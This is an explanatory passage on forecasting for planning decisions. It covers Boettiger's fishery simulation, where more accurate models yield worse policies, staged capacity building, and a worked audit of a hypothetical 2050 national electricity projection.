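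Attaching a probability to each scenario would not solve this problem, because a detailed story is very unlikely to come true exactly. If a scenario combines five independent developments, each with an even chance, its probability is about 3%. Probabilities make more sense for ranges, such as energy use between 90 and 110 units. Kaack and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both a range, to show how uncertain the outcome is, and scenarios, to explain what could cause it.

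### Decisions that depend less on the forecast

Craig and colleagues advise forecasters to start from the decision a forecast is meant to inform, and planners to prefer strategies that work even when forecasts are wrong. They give the example of computer companies that began to assemble machines only after customers ordered them, so they no longer had to predict sales of each model.

A utility can do something similar by building in steps. Suppose it can build four generating units together for $360 million, or one at a time for $100 million each. Building in steps saves $160 million if only two units turn out to be needed, but costs $40 million more if all four are. If these are the only two possibilities, building everything at once is cheaper on average only when the chance of needing four units is above 80%. The utility therefore only has to judge whether high growth is that likely, which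 it can do without a precise forecast.

This advantage depends on being able to build the later units in time. If construction takes eight years and a shortage would be very expensive, the utility may have to commit early. Planners also cannot prepare for every imaginable future. When they decide which ones to take seriously, they make rough judgements of probability, even if they never write down a number.

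More accurate forecasts can even lead to worse decisions. In *The Forecast Trap*, Boettiger (2022) simulated a fishery with five species, gave its manager a choice of two simplified models, and scored the resulting fishing policies on a mix of conservation and catches. Model A accurately predicted the numbers of bass and cormorants, but the policy that looked best under it achieved only 38% of the best possible score. Model B's forecasts were much less accurate, yet its policy came close to the best possible score.

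A simple model of a single fish stock shows how this can happen:

yearly growth = r × stock × (1 − stock/K)

Here r is a growth rate and K is the largest stock the water can support. The stock grows fastest when it is half of K, whatever the value of r. A manager who wants the largest long-run catch should keep the stock near that size, if random swings are small and future catches count as much as present ones. A model that sets r at twice its true value will forecast badly but still give the right target. A model that is more accurate at most stock sizes but puts peak growth at too small a stock will forecast better but lead to overfishing.

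The manager gets no warning, because the accurate model predicted the poor catches. In one of Boettiger's simulations, the manager began 99% confident in the model with the better policy, compared both models' forecasts with the first results, and switched to the model that led to overfishing.

These results come from simulations, and Boettiger does not claim to know how common the problem is in practice. More accurate forecasts will often lead to better decisions. The risk is greatest when a manager considers too few models, so Boettiger suggests adding more models and occasionally trying actions that none of them recommends. A manager could also do without a forecast and catch slightly more if the stock has grown and slightly less if it has not. This rule works reasonably well for many different growth curves, though it is not the best possible.

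### An audit of a 25-year projection

Outsiders can check a projection only if its authors publish their assumptions. Craig and colleagues describe how Will Keepin, a visiting scholar at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, examined an energy study there that had taken years and cost millions of dollars. He reproduced its results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of the study's key assumptions, so the large model had added little to what its authors had assumed.

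Suppose a ministry projects that its country's electricity use will rise from 100 TWh in 2025 to 200 TWh in 2050, and a utility asks an auditor whether to build enough capacity to meet that demand. The auditor first checks whether the figure is a forecast, and learns from the ministry's notes that the ministry assumed current laws would stay in place, including a ban on new petrol cars from 2035. The figure is therefore a projection, and part of it depends on future governments keeping the ban.

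The auditor then converts the total into a growth rate. Doubling in 25 years requires growth of 2.8% a year, but electricity use grew by 1.2% a year over the past 25. With a volatility of 2%, the uncertainty in that average is 0.4 percentage points, so the past trend is unlikely to be due to chance. The ministry expects the economy to grow by 1.8% a year, down from 2%. Its projection therefore holds only if electricity use per unit of output rises by about 1% a year, after falling by 0.8% a year over the past 25 years.

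Next, the auditor looks for what could cause this reversal. The country has 10 million cars, which would use about 25 TWh a year if they were all electric. Data centre developers have signed contracts for 1.5 GW, which comes to about 8 TWh a year if the centres use 60% of that capacity on average. Adding both to the past trend gives 168 TWh, and nobody has identified what would use the other 32 TWh.

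| Method | Electricity use in 2050 |
|---|---|
| Persistence forecast | 100 TWh |
| Past growth continues | 135 TWh |
| Past growth, electric cars and signed contracts | 168 TWh |
| Ministry's projection | 200 TWh |

Suppose the ministry's ten-year electricity projections had the same nine errors as in the earlier example. Those errors average 7% in size, whereas a persistence forecast would typically have been about 11% too low. The ministry has therefore shown some skill, though the auditor should also compare the projections with a simple trend line, which is harder to beat when growth is steady.

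The standard deviation of those ten-year errors was 8%. If errors build up like a random walk, it grows to about 13% after 25 years. If they come mainly from a wrong growth rate, it grows to 20%, which gives a 90% range of 144 to 278 TWh around the ministry's figure. That range excludes 135 TWh, the result if past growth continued, so the choice of centre matters at least as much as the width. The ministry's record may also be a poor guide if none of its earlier projections required growth to more than double.

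The auditor can compare this with a random walk based on the past 25 years. With a drift of 1.2% and a volatility of 2%, the 90% range is 107 to 170 TWh, and the chance of reaching 200 TWh is about 0.3%. These figures assume the drift will not change. If a structural break could typically shift average growth by one percentage point, the range widens to 84 to 216 TWh and the chance rises to 8%. Centring the wider range on 168 TWh, to include the cars and data centres, raises the chance to 27%.

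The auditor cannot defend any of these probabilities precisely, but under all of them 200 TWh is less likely than not. The utility still has to allow for that possibility. By 2033, electricity use would reach 110 TWh on the past trend and 125 TWh on the ministry's path. The utility could build enough capacity to supply 110 TWh and secure sites and permits for another 15 TWh.

The utility should also decide now what evidence would make it start building the rest. A rise in the growth of national electricity use from 1.2% to 2.8% would take about eight years to notice. If a power station takes five years to build, the utility would do better to watch car sales and how much electricity the new data centres actually use.
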